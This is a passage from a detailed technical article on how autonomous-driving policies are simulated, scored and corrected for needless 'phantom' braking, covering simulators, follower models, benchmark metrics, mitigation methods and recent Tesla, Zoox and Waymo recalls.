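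A good match with recordings is also weak evidence of how a policy drives once its actions affect what happens next. Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with two that they trained in simulators. The recording-trained policy matched the recorded human paths best, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But in closed-loop tests it settled into a good lane position in only 5 of 24 cases, while the other two did so in all 24. These tests covered steering, but the same problem would affect braking.

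### Game engines

A game-engine simulator such as CARLA draws each image from a 3D model of the scene, so the engineer knows the exact distance to every surface. This makes it the easiest place to run the missing test described earlier, which changes an object's apparent distance by a known amount and records the commanded deceleration. When the policy brakes, the images it receives next also fully reflect the effect of braking.

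The policy still has to infer distance from the picture, so depth ambiguity can occur in CARLA, but it may differ from the ambiguity on the road. Cao and colleagues point out that artists and engineers build most of these simulated worlds by hand, which limits their realism and variety. A network might ignore every shadow in CARLA and brake for real ones, or the reverse. In their CARLA runs, Pham Cong and colleagues left out two parts of their distance estimate that they had trained on real images, so the simulated drives used a cruder estimate than their tests on road recordings did.

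Simulated lidar can also be too clean. According to *MirrorGuard*, CARLA's lidar treats every surface as matt, so shiny surfaces never produce false points. The researchers had to add their own sensor model before false objects could appear. Testing a lidar-equipped policy in unmodified CARLA therefore reveals little about false objects caused by reflections.

### Re-projecting images through estimated depth

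Another kind of simulator takes a recorded image and redraws it from a slightly different position. It estimates the distance of every pixel, places the pixels in three dimensions and projects them into a camera at the new position. Goff and colleagues at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, trained policies this way and list the method's faults.

While the vehicle stays on the recorded path, an error in the depth map does no harm, because the redrawn image is simply the original. The error takes effect when the policy brakes. Suppose an object is at distance *Z*, the depth map puts it at *Z*ₑ, and braking has left the vehicle *m* metres behind its recorded position. The object should now appear at *Z* + *m*. In the redrawn image it appears at

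*Z* + *m*·*Z*/*Z*ₑ.

If the object is 60 m away but its depth in the map is 45 m, each metre that the vehicle drops back looks like 1.33 m. Braking then seems more effective than it is, and the policy may release the brakes too soon. If the depth in the map is 80 m, each metre looks like only 0.75 m, and the policy may brake for longer than it would on the road.

The redrawn images also get worse as the camera moves away from its recorded position. Goff and colleagues typically keep it within 4 m of that position and note that this limit is especially restrictive for motion along the road. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² while the recorded car drives on falls 4 m behind in about 1.2 seconds, so it leaves the usable range before a follower with a 1.5-second reaction time has touched the brakes.

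Less obviously, the visual flaws depend on how far the vehicle has strayed from the recording. Goff and colleagues found that a policy can use these flaws to predict which action the training will reward, which they call cheating. To discourage this, they limited the image features to roughly 700 bits of information. Without such a limit, a policy could brake sensibly in the simulator by relying on a clue that is absent on the road. The method also assumes that other road users do not react, and it renders reflections and lighting badly at night, when distance is often hardest to judge.

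In a companion post, Goff and colleagues write that comma.ai nevertheless shipped a model trained by re-projection to control speed as well as steering. They give no figures for how often it braked needlessly.

### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Newer methods fit a full 3D model to a recording. One, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered views match the recorded frames. Distance is then estimated from many views of the same object instead of guessed from one image, and lidar can help determine the camera's position. *Pensieve Perception* (Hess, 2025) describes NeuRAD and SplatAD, two methods that render camera images and lidar data from the same rebuilt scene. This is useful for a policy that uses both sensors, because a ghost may appear only when they disagree.

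Hess describes NeuRAD as making "sensor-realistic" closed-loop simulation possible. Such claims usually rest on how closely rendered images or lidar points match recorded ones. For this failure, it is more relevant to measure whether a policy brakes for the same shadows in the rendered and recorded data, and it can behave differently even when the rendered images look excellent. The sign may also look sharper from 150 m in a rebuilt scene than it did to the real camera, because the scene is fitted to frames taken close to the sign as well as far from it.

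The choice of recordings can also remove the hard cases. Cao and colleagues discard scenes in which water droplets or lens flare disturbed the cameras, and then scenes whose reconstruction looks poor. This is sensible for a general benchmark, but it probably removes some of the most useful scenes for studying needless braking.

Their benchmark, NAVSIM v2, also simulates hard stops poorly. The policy first plans four seconds of driving from a real image, and the simulator carries out that plan without revision. The policy then plans again from images rendered in advance at positions around where the human driver ended up. These positions allow for acceleration or braking of up to 4 m/s², and those closest to the end of the first plan count most towards the result. From 20 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² covers 48 m in four seconds, but one braking at 6 m/s² stops after 33 m. The closest prepared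 image is then about 15 m too far ahead, so the second stage cannot test whether the policy would pull away again after such a stop.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is a network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the vehicle's motion. It doesn't use a depth map, so it avoids depth-map errors, and it can in principle show any manoeuvre. But it isn't constrained to keep the objects it generates at consistent distances.

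Low resolution limits how well the world model built by Goff and colleagues can represent distant objects. They shrink the video to 256 pixels across and then compress it by a factor of eight in each direction. If the camera's field of view is 40° (an assumed value), a lorry 2.5 m wide at 150 m covers about six pixels, less than the width of one compressed cell. The network must then fill in much of the detail that would distinguish the lorry from a sign.

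The generated motion can also fall short of what the policy commanded. When Goff and colleagues told the model to move the vehicle half a metre sideways, the images showed a smaller movement on average over 1,500 runs. They did not report the same test for braking. If braking is affected similarly, the images would show the vehicle slowing less than commanded, which might lead the policy to brake harder.

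Their model also receives images from a few seconds later in the recording and generates a drive that ends where those images were taken. This teaches a policy to recover from small errors. But a model built this way is poorly suited to testing what happens after a policy stops for a shadow, because the stopped car cannot end up where a human who drove on did. The company's road trial of the world-model policy did not test this either, because a conventional cruise control with radar handled the speed.

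### What different followers do behind the same braking

In log replay, the follower repeats its recorded motion, so it drives into any car that brakes more than the recorded one did. If a car brakes to a stop from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², even a follower three seconds behind will hit it at full speed. Counting such collisions would penalise every hard stop, including the justified ones. If an engineer ignores all rear-end collisions in replay to avoid this, they will also miss the dangerous ones.

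A follower that responds to the car ahead is better, but many such models respond perfectly. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. Cao and colleagues use it for the other vehicles in NAVSIM v2, whereas the first version of the benchmark replayed them. The model sets the follower's acceleration to

*a*·[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²], with *d* = *s*₀ + *v*·*T* + *v*·Δ*v* / (2·√(*a*·*b*)).

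Here *s* is the actual gap and *d* is the gap the follower wants, which grows with the follower's speed *v* and the closing speed Δ*v*. The other values are the driver's preferred speed *v*₀, headway *T*, standstill gap *s*₀, normal acceleration *a* and comfortable braking *b*. The formula includes no reaction delay, so the follower begins to brake as soon as the car ahead slows and Δ*v* rises.

The table compares followers 30 m behind a car travelling at 30 m/s, in the two braking cases worked out earlier. The Intelligent Driver Model row uses illustrative settings (*a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², *T* = 0.9 s, *s*₀ = 2 m, *v*₀ = 33 m/s). Speeds in the table are closing speeds at impact.

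| Follower | Car ahead stops at 6 m/s² | Car ahead loses 9 m/s over two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded motion | Collision at 19 m/s | Collision at 9 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model, no delay | Stops about 2 m short | No collision |
| Reacts after 1.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Collision at 9 m/s | No collision |
| Reacts after 1.75 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Collision at 10.5 m/s | No collision |

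The replayed follower crashes in both cases, and the idealised follower crashes in neither. Only the delayed followers distinguish the dangerous stop from the brief slowing. The idealised follower avoids a crash only because it starts braking early. Its deceleration peaks below 6 m/s², which doesn't require unusual brakes.

A simulation that uses only the average reaction time can miss collisions. Suppose 30% of drivers react after 1.0 second, 40% after 1.5, 20% after 2.0 and 10% after 2.5, which gives an average of 1.55 seconds. With a headway of 1.8 seconds and equal brakes, a driver with the average reaction time avoids a stopping car, but the slowest 30% hit it. The simulation would show no collisions, so each scene needs repeated runs with reaction times drawn from a realistic spread.

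Drivers probably also react later when the car ahead brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. If a lorry is blocking the lane, the driver behind may see it and start to slow before the car ahead does. If the road is clear, the brake lights are the only warning, and the driver can see no reason for them. If so, using the same reaction time in both scenes of a pair will make needless braking look safer than it is.

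### A follower who reacts after 1.75 seconds

*MirrorGuard* includes a closed-loop test of what happens behind a vehicle that stops for an object that isn't there. Autoware drove a simulated vehicle through a right turn in CARLA, with a false object in its lidar data. The vehicle behind it obeyed a standard car-following model but reacted to the braking after 1.75 seconds, which is within the range that other researchers have measured for unexpected events.

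The follower ran into the vehicle in all five runs with the false object. No collisions occurred in 14 comparison runs without the object or with software that filtered it out. In ten similar runs with no follower, the vehicle typically stood still for 0.88 seconds, and always for less than two. A policy can therefore cause a rear-end collision even if it recovers from its mistake almost at once.

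The speeds were low, since the undisturbed vehicle slowed to about 2 m/s in the turn. If the follower was travelling at a similar speed, it covered only 3.5 m in 1.75 seconds and must have been very close. The paper does not report the headway, so readers cannot tell whether the follower was tailgating or queueing normally. The five runs were also nearly identical, differing mainly in when the software started up, so crashes in all five demonstrate the mechanism but do not establish a crash rate.

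Repeating the test over a range of headways and reaction times would be more informative, because an engineer could then report the shortest headway at which, say, 95% of simulated followers avoid a collision. A policy that needs a two-second gap behind it in an ordinary, harmless scene is more dangerous than one that needs half a second, and engineers can make this comparison without guessing how closely people drive.

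### How a good score can hide dangerous braking

NAVSIM v2 extends the scoring formula described earlier:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × *DDC* × *TLC* × (5·*EP* + 5·*TTC* + 2·*LK* + 2·*HC* + 2·*EC*) / 16.

The new terms are driving in the right direction (*DDC*), obeying traffic lights (*TLC*), lane keeping (*LK*) and two measures of comfort (*HC* and *EC*). As before, *NC* covers only at-fault collisions, *EP* is progress and *TTC* is time to collision. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the benchmark doesn't penalise the policy for breaking it. Like the earlier formula, this one has no term for how hard a following vehicle had to brake.

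Suppose a policy travelling at 20 m/s meets the shadow of a bridge and brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, slowing to 8 m/s, then accelerates at 2 m/s². In four seconds it covers 48 m instead of 80 m, so its progress is 0.6. If it fails both comfort terms and gets full marks on the remaining terms, its score is (3 + 5 + 2) / 16 = 0.63.

If a motorcyclist 0.7 seconds behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the rider hits the car at a closing speed of about 6 m/s. The score stays at 0.63 unless the car in front is at fault under the rules, in which case the score can drop to zero. An idealised follower would not hit the car, so there would be no collision to classify.

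The problem is even harder to see in an average over many scenes. If the policy brakes like this once in every 100 such scenes and drives the rest perfectly, it scores 0.996. A second policy that never brakes needlessly but makes 5% less progress everywhere scores 0.984. The dangerous policy therefore ranks higher, although braking like this once in 100 four-second scenes means doing so every 8 km at this speed.

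Scoring rules differ between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. For example, nuPlan's closed-loop tests don't support the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping or *EC*. Before relying on a score, an engineer can therefore submit three scripted drives: a smooth one, one with a needless hard stop on an empty road, and one with the same stop and a following vehicle that hits the car. If the last two get the same score, the score leaves out the harm to the follower, and the engineer has to count it separately.

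### Missed and unnecessary braking on 155 routes

Pham Cong and colleagues do count both kinds of error. They chose 155 routes from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark. On these routes, the vehicle has to brake for other vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists but never has to steer round them. They ran each route three times with different traffic. One program steered and set the target speed but couldn't detect other road users, while a braking controller used a single front camera. The controller estimated the deceleration needed to stop before hitting any object in a corridor 2.4 m wide. It slowed the car if this estimate reached 1 m/s² and braked hard if it reached 3.5 m/s².

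| What the controller worked from | Missed braking per drive | Unnecessary hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object positions | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Image 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Image 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| Image 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Full image, 1,600 pixels wide | 0.32 | 4.77 | 1.3% |
| Low resolution, with selected areas checked at high resolution | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

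The full-size image led to less missed braking than any of the smaller ones, but also to the most unnecessary hard braking. A comparison based only on missed braking would therefore favour the highest resolution. With sharper images, the detector may pick up more distant objects and misjudge their positions, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

The selective method in the last row, which the paper proposes, starts with a small image and works out where an unseen object would change the controller's decision. It then examines those areas in more detail, along with any objects already making the controller brake. It had significantly less unnecessary hard braking than every other camera version, but its advantage in missed braking was significant only against the versions using the two smallest images. It also had the fewest collisions, though the counts were small, with two in 465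 drives against five to eight for the others.

Even this best version braked hard unnecessarily more than 1,400 times. Not all of these were ghosts, because the study also counts hard stops where gentle slowing would have been enough. The routes require braking, and the controller is a hand-written rule fed by an object detector, so the rates don't indicate how often an end-to-end policy would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

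The collision figures leave out rear impacts, the harm most likely to follow from those 1,400 needless braking events. Pham Cong and colleagues do not count a collision as preventable if it was a side or rear impact, or if the need to brake arose too late. They acknowledge that the experiment characterises braking behaviour and not driving safety. A natural next step would be to rerun each event with a following vehicle that reacts after a delay, at several headways, to estimate the harm.

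### Checking a simulator against road events

Accurate geometry does not guarantee that simulated results carry over to the road. *MirrorGuard* compared its lidar simulation with a real indoor scan and found that the measured points around the false object lay a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated ones. It then trained five published networks in simulation to recognise false lidar points. On new simulated drives, each network found at least 96.6% of the false points, but on real recordings, fewer than 3% of the points each network flagged were false. The networks had evidently learned something about the simulator that didn't hold for the real sensor, and a driving policy could do the same.

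Agreement with another simulator is also not enough to validate a simulator. Cao and colleagues compared their method's scores for 83 planners with nuPlan's closed-loop scores and found a strong correlation (*R*² = 0.8, against 0.7 for a single-stage test). But nuPlan is itself a simulator, and the planners received true object positions, so the comparison did not test the rendered images.

Data from field use are closer to what a developer needs, but they have to measure the failure in question. Goff and colleagues report that drivers used the world-model policy for 52% of the distance they travelled, compared with 48% for the re-projection policy. Drivers evidently found the steering useful, but the figures don't show how often either policy braked needlessly.

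The engineer can start by checking the simulator on single frames. This means rendering recorded frames from the camera's original positions, giving the policy both the real and rendered versions, and comparing the decelerations it plans. Some difference is normal, given how sensitive Pham Cong and colleagues' controller was to a one-pixel shift, so the engineer applies the same shift to the real frames as a baseline. If rendering changes the planned braking much more often than the shift does, the simulator is altering the evidence the policy acts on.

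Suppose an engineer tests the simulator on whole events by rebuilding 50 scenes in which the policy braked needlessly on the road and 50 similar scenes in which it drove on. In simulation, the policy brakes in 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. The simulator has reproduced 80% of the failures (95% confidence interval about 67% to 89%) but has also produced false braking in 10% of the harmless scenes. If only one scene in 1,000 provokes needless braking on the road, the false failures would outnumber the genuine ones by about 100 to one. The engineer should therefore look for each simulated failure in real recordings of similar places before correcting the policy. The scenes used to test the simulator should not be ones that developers used to tune it, or its agreement with the road will look better than it is.

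The simulated followers need a separate comparison with real ones. The gaps and braking that investigators record behind each road event can be used for this, as long as they also record when the follower began to slow. The simulated followers should show a similar spread of gaps, braking and reaction times, including the slow reactions. Collisions are too rare to compare, but every event has a smallest gap, and if simulated followers never get as close as real ones do, the simulator underestimates the risk of collision.

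The most demanding check of a simulator is to compare its predictions, made in advance, with what happens on the road. Suppose a fleet records 20 unnecessary hard-braking events over a certain distance, and the simulator predicts that a software update will halve them. If the updated fleet records 18 over the same distance, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because a true average of 10 would produce 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time. A count of 13 would be compatible with either a halving or no change, so the fleet would have to drive further to distinguish between them.

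## Correcting the policy and showing that the correction worked

Some corrections only change when the policy acts. Others change what it senses or how it learns, which takes much more work, so a developer would normally try the simpler ones first. Almost all corrections of either kind can also make the policy slower to brake for something real. To show that a correction worked, the developer therefore has to count how often the policy fails to react in time to real hazards, as well as how often it reacts to hazards that aren't there.

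### Waiting for a few more frames

The simplest remedy is to delay hard braking until the object has appeared in three further frames. If the camera takes 10 frames a second and each frame has an independent 10% chance of containing a false detection, all three frames will contain one only 0.1% of the time. The delay lasts 0.3 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 9 m.

In practice the gain is smaller, because a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually looks like one in the next. If a ghost has a 90% chance of persisting from each frame to the next, 73% of ghosts outlast the three-frame wait. A ghost that comes from camera pitch on a bend can last for seconds. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) simulated ghosts that typically lasted two or three frames, and the wait would remove most of those. But the researchers chose that duration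 for the simulation and did not measure it on a road.

The wait also delays braking for real obstacles. A vehicle with just enough room to stop at 6 m/s² will hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s if it starts braking 9 m later. The delay is longer for faint objects. If the detector finds a distant lorry in only half the frames, it needs 14 frames on average to find it three times in a row, during which the vehicle travels 42 m.

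A looser rule, such as any three of five frames, reduces that delay. It doubles the chance of confirming the faint lorry within five frames, from 25% to 50%, but it also triples the share of independent ghosts that pass, from about 0.3% to 0.9%. Under either rule, the vehicle can ease off while it waits and brake hard only after confirmation.

### Adding a second kind of sensor

A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose a camera reports ghost obstacles in 1% of clear scenes and misses 1% of real obstacles, while a radar has a 5% rate for each error. If their errors are independent and the vehicle brakes only when both detect something, ghosts fall to 0.05% but misses rise to almost 6%. If it brakes when either detects something, misses fall to 0.05% but ghosts rise to almost 6%.

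Weighing the evidence works better than either rule. In the earlier example, the dark shape had a 10% chance of being a lorry. Suppose lidar gets no return from a real lorry 1% of the time, and no return from an empty lane 95% of the time. If nothing comes back, the chance of a lorry drops to about 0.12%, well below the 1% that justified braking hard with a car two seconds behind. A radar return would leave the chance near 10%, because signs and lorries both reflect radio waves.

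The calculation requires knowing how often the second sensor fails. If rain raises the lidar's failure rate from 1% to 20%, the chance of a lorry falls only to 2.3%. That still justifies braking, but a policy that kept using the 1% figure would drive on.

Tesla's switch to cameras alone, described earlier, is only weak evidence that adding a second sensor reduces needless braking. Radar may have ruled out some false obstacles, but it also produces its own, and NHTSA's summaries don't include braking rates for similar cars with and without radar.

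### Training on uncertain perception

A policy trained only on perfect object lists sees no examples of listed objects that don't exist, so it can't learn to doubt any of them. Bühler and colleagues therefore trained one on imperfect lists. Its input was a top-down map of the scene that included the perception system's confidence that each object existed. The demonstrations came from an autopilot that knew the objects' true positions and drove straight through false detections, so the policy could learn at which confidence values to ignore an object.

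The experiment used the CARLA simulator, with 175,000 training frames from one simulated town and test drives in another. Ghosts appeared near the vehicle with 10% probability and usually had low confidence. "Jerk" in the table is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a higher figure means rougher driving.

| Policy and test | Average speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
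| Trained on perfect lists, no ghosts | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Same policy, ghosts present, confidence ignored | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Same policy, low-confidence objects discarded | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Trained with confidence values | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

Training with confidence values restored the policy's full speed and smoothness. It also worked slightly better than discarding low-confidence objects, which requires someone to choose a cut-off. But only the policy that braked for every object that wasn't there avoided all collisions. Bühler and colleagues warn that the collision figures have little statistical weight. The published success rates differ by multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 drives per test, so a 5% collision rate may mean only two collisions.

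Some of the set-up favoured the method. It assumed that perception detected every important object, so the policy could miss a real object only by disregarding it. Cutting the policy's view to 18 m did not reduce its success rate, so the test provides little evidence of how it would respond to a shape 150 m away on a motorway. In a more realistic trial with a simulated lidar detector, the new policy collided in 5% of drives, while a policy that discarded low-confidence objects collided in 10% with a 32-beam lidar and 5% with a 64-beam one.

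The training objective could also make the policy brake too rarely. It minimised absolute error, which favours the median response. If objects with a certain confidence value are real 40% of the time, the autopilot drives on in most of those cases, and the policy will tend to do the same. In the earlier example, hard braking was justified at a probability of 1%. A developer could make the policy start braking at that probability by giving each example with a real obstacle 99 times the weight of one with a ghost.

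### Grading the response to uncertainty

A graded response to uncertainty avoids the abrupt handover that a fixed threshold causes. The adaptive safety filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026 sets its strictness by percentiles of the policy's uncertainty. Below the 95th percentile, it lets the vehicle approach others more freely than a standard filter would. Above that, it becomes stricter, and beyond the 97.5th percentile it tightens twice as steeply.

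They compared it with other designs at simulated junctions without signals:

| Design | Reached destination | Got stuck | Collided or broke a traffic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Switch to a recovery policy at a fixed risk level | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Same policy without a filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The graded filter was as safe as the fixed one here and rarely left the vehicle stuck. In denser traffic, where the vehicle had to turn left across oncoming cars, the graded filter had more collisions and violations than the fixed one (7.9% against 3.4%), but the fixed filter left the vehicle stuck in 88% of those drives.

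The comparison probably understates how well fixed filters can perform. Li and colleagues set the fixed filter's parameters to minimise violations, and a vehicle that barely moves commits few violations. A fixed setting that allowed slightly more risk might have got the vehicle through the junction. The simulator also supplied exact positions, so the uncertainty was about an action's outcome, not the distance to an object.

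A graded response can also be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that might slow but not stop on faster roads when they met a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. Slowing gives the policy more time to decide, but the policy also needs a point at which it stops if it is still unsure.

How much uncertainty matters depends on what is nearby. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle that accounts for uncertainty about the vehicle's motion where that uncertainty could lead it into a hazard. The team's earlier software capped speed according to how near or dense the hazards were, which they found too conservative. They report that the new planner drives faster and more safely. A road vehicle could apply the same principle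 to distance errors, which matter more on a bend than on a straight road.

### Keeping a stop and a continuation open

A contingency plan starts with a stretch of driving that suits both possibilities, then splits into one branch that stops and another that drives on. The planner rejects any opening stretch that would make either branch impossible. The reference driver in the earlier test scenario behaves this way.

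If the shape is a sign, slowing to 24 m/s and then accelerating back to 30 at 1 m/s² delays the vehicle by about one second in total. The main danger is that the plan includes a stopping branch the vehicle could not actually carry out. With the earlier pitch error, an object 120 m away could appear to be at 141 m, and a planner relying on that figure would begin to brake 21 m too late. The planner should base the stop on the nearest distance consistent with the data.

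*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (2022) trains two complete policies to cross a simulated junction. The main policy drives as fast as it safely can. The backup earns a reward for driving at different speeds from the main policy, and it learned to drive more slowly. A planner simulates both against the possible behaviour of other drivers and selects the one that crashes less often.

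The backup has to take over in situations that the main policy has created, so half its training runs began in such situations. This practice raised its rate of successful crossings from 88.5% to 95.4%. The main policy's rate was only 49.6% when other drivers behaved in unfamiliar ways. The uncertainty was about those drivers, but the training method should also work for a fallback controller that must take over at 30 m/s with a car close behind.

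### Moving to gain information

A vehicle can sometimes resolve an ambiguity by changing its viewpoint. With the camera from the earlier example (focal length 1,000 pixels), moving half a metre sideways shifts the image of an object 60 m away by about 8 pixels and one 120 m away by about 4. At motorway speed, driving on reveals more, because in one second at 30 m/s a stationary object 60 m away doubles in apparent size while one 120 m away grows by a third. Sideways movement is most useful when the vehicle is creeping forward, for example at a junction with a blocked view.

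In 2,880 further simulations, Wang and colleagues removed parts of their information-seeking planner, described earlier. With a fixed safety margin instead of an adaptive one, the planner collided in 0.5% of runs and took 7.9 seconds on average. The full version collided in 0.9% of runs but averaged 5.6 seconds and succeeded more often (92.9% against 86.7%). When the planner sought information without adapting its margin, it collided in 2.1% of runs.

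Relaxing the margin as confidence grows leads to slightly more collisions than keeping it fixed. Information-seeking may also disturb the traffic behind. In the merging tests, the full planner used about ten times as much control effort (a measure of how strongly it accelerates and brakes) as the least active method. The simulations contained only two vehicles, so they could not show how a following vehicle would respond.

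### Including the follower in the input and the reward

All these remedies work better if the policy knows how close the follower is. At 30 m/s, a follower with the same reaction time and brakes as before needs 120 m to stop, so the vehicle's own stopping distance plus the gap behind it has to be at least 120 m:

| Follower's headway | Hardest constant braking that avoids a rear-end crash | Room needed ahead |
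|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 6.0 m/s² | 75 m |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | 90 m |
| 0.7 s | 4.5 m/s² | 99 m |

A policy that detects a car following one second behind can start braking 15 m earlier and prevent that driver from crashing. Braking earlier protects the driver behind even when the obstacle is real, which none of the methods for removing phantom obstacles can do.

The policy needs rear-facing sensor data as input, and the reward has to give it a reason to use them, for example by subtracting points whenever the vehicle behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s². Training also needs simulated following vehicles with realistic reaction delays. Li and colleagues penalise any collision and any gap below 2 m to the nearest vehicle, which could be the one behind. At 10 m/s, however, 2 m is a headway of only 0.2 seconds, so the gap penalty takes effect just before an impact.

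A policy that detects the follower may still respond badly. One of the crashes that led to Zoox's 2025 recall happened because the vehicle braked for a motorcyclist approaching from behind. The policy may also fail to brake for a child because a motorcycle is close behind, if the reward gives the follower too much weight. Every test of this remedy should therefore include real obstacles with somebody close behind.

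### When the vehicle is not cautious enough

A developer who applies these remedies too aggressively will get a policy that drives on when it should slow down. Recent cases involving Tesla, Zoox and Waymo show this behavior, although the published documents do not link any of them to an attempt to reduce needless braking.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that glare or something in the air had impaired its view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected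 three of the nine crashes.

Perception failed here, and the system also misjudged how well it could see. A graded response would not have helped, because it depends on the uncertainty estimate rising when the view gets worse.

Zoox's case contains both errors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away. If it had slowed at the edge of the smoke, it might not have needed to brake hard inside. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events. The failure was mainly one of perception, because the software might not detect heavy smoke. But a human driver might also have inferred an emergency from the smoke.

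Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one of them for vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and 4,488 recalled vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

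The other recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved off and hit another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) covers an Austin crash that appears to be the same one. It gives a speed of 8 mph and lists no injuries.

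The vehicle had evidently perceived the signal, because it obeyed it at first. But it didn't treat the instruction as still in force once the person who gave it was out of sight. Filtering out ghosts can make this kind of error more likely, since a rule that quickly drops anything no longer visible removes hidden people as well as brief ghosts.

Handling closed lanes also requires understanding the situation, though a vehicle may fail to recognise the signs and cones too. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another Waymo that tried to pass a police car that was weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back. Better distance estimates would not help the policy understand what the police car was doing.

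| Case | Main concern | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, reduced visibility | Perception | NHTSA moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026 |
| Zoox, smoke | Mostly perception | Zoox released updated software to all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July 2026 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Mostly understanding | On 20 November 2026 Waymo was still working on a remedy and had halted freeway driving across the US |
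| Waymo, hand signals | Understanding | Waymo completed the update on 6 November 2026 |

### Reporting ghosts and misses together

A developer can always reduce needless braking by raising the threshold for braking. To show a real improvement, they have to compare the new policy with the old one at a similar rate of misses. In this invented example, each policy drives through 1,000 harmless scenes and 1,000 with a real obstacle:

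| Policy | Needless hard braking | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 5 |
| New | 8 | 9 |
| Old, with a higher braking threshold | 8 | 9 |

Changing one number would have achieved as much as the new policy did. The correction would have been worthwhile if the new policy had produced 8 needless stops with 5 misses.

The rise from 5 misses to 9 may also be due to chance. Suppose the new policy missed six obstacles that the old one had caught, and caught two that the old one had missed. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time. The developer therefore needs more scenes with real obstacles before claiming that safety has or has not fallen. Paired scenarios provide one scene with a real obstacle for every harmless scene.

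### Rerunning old scenarios and holding out new ones

After every correction, the developer should rerun the scenarios that prompted earlier corrections. A change that stops the vehicle from braking for shadows might also affect how it responds to smoke, and an engineer working on shadows may not think to check.

The developer also needs to test the policy on scenarios that nobody used for tuning, because the old ones can't show whether it has learned a general lesson or just those examples. If the developer has recordings from 50 bridges, they could tune on 40 and keep every recording from the other ten for the final test. Holding out random frames is not enough, because frames from the same bridge are nearly identical. If the developer makes further changes after looking at the test results, they will need new bridges for the next test.

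Bühler and colleagues tried a modest version of this by changing the statistics of the confidence values between training and testing. The policy's success rate fell from 97.5% to between 90% and 92.5%.

Waymo's freeway recalls show why variety matters, since a manoeuvre that avoids one hazard can lead into another. The company had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 for entering construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. According to the recall notice, the cause was a failure to recognise the zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

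Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that freeway service resumed in the summer. The eleven new incidents began by October. Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances, so they may have a different cause, but the June correction did not cover every kind of closure its vehicles would meet.

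Waymo's correction for school buses raises a similar doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus but moved off before its red lights stopped flashing. It also mentions features that keep the vehicles from impeding priority traffic. If one of these features caused the early departures, a measure meant to prevent obstruction created a new danger. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the November 2025 update. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the update had failed.

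### How many miles without an event are enough

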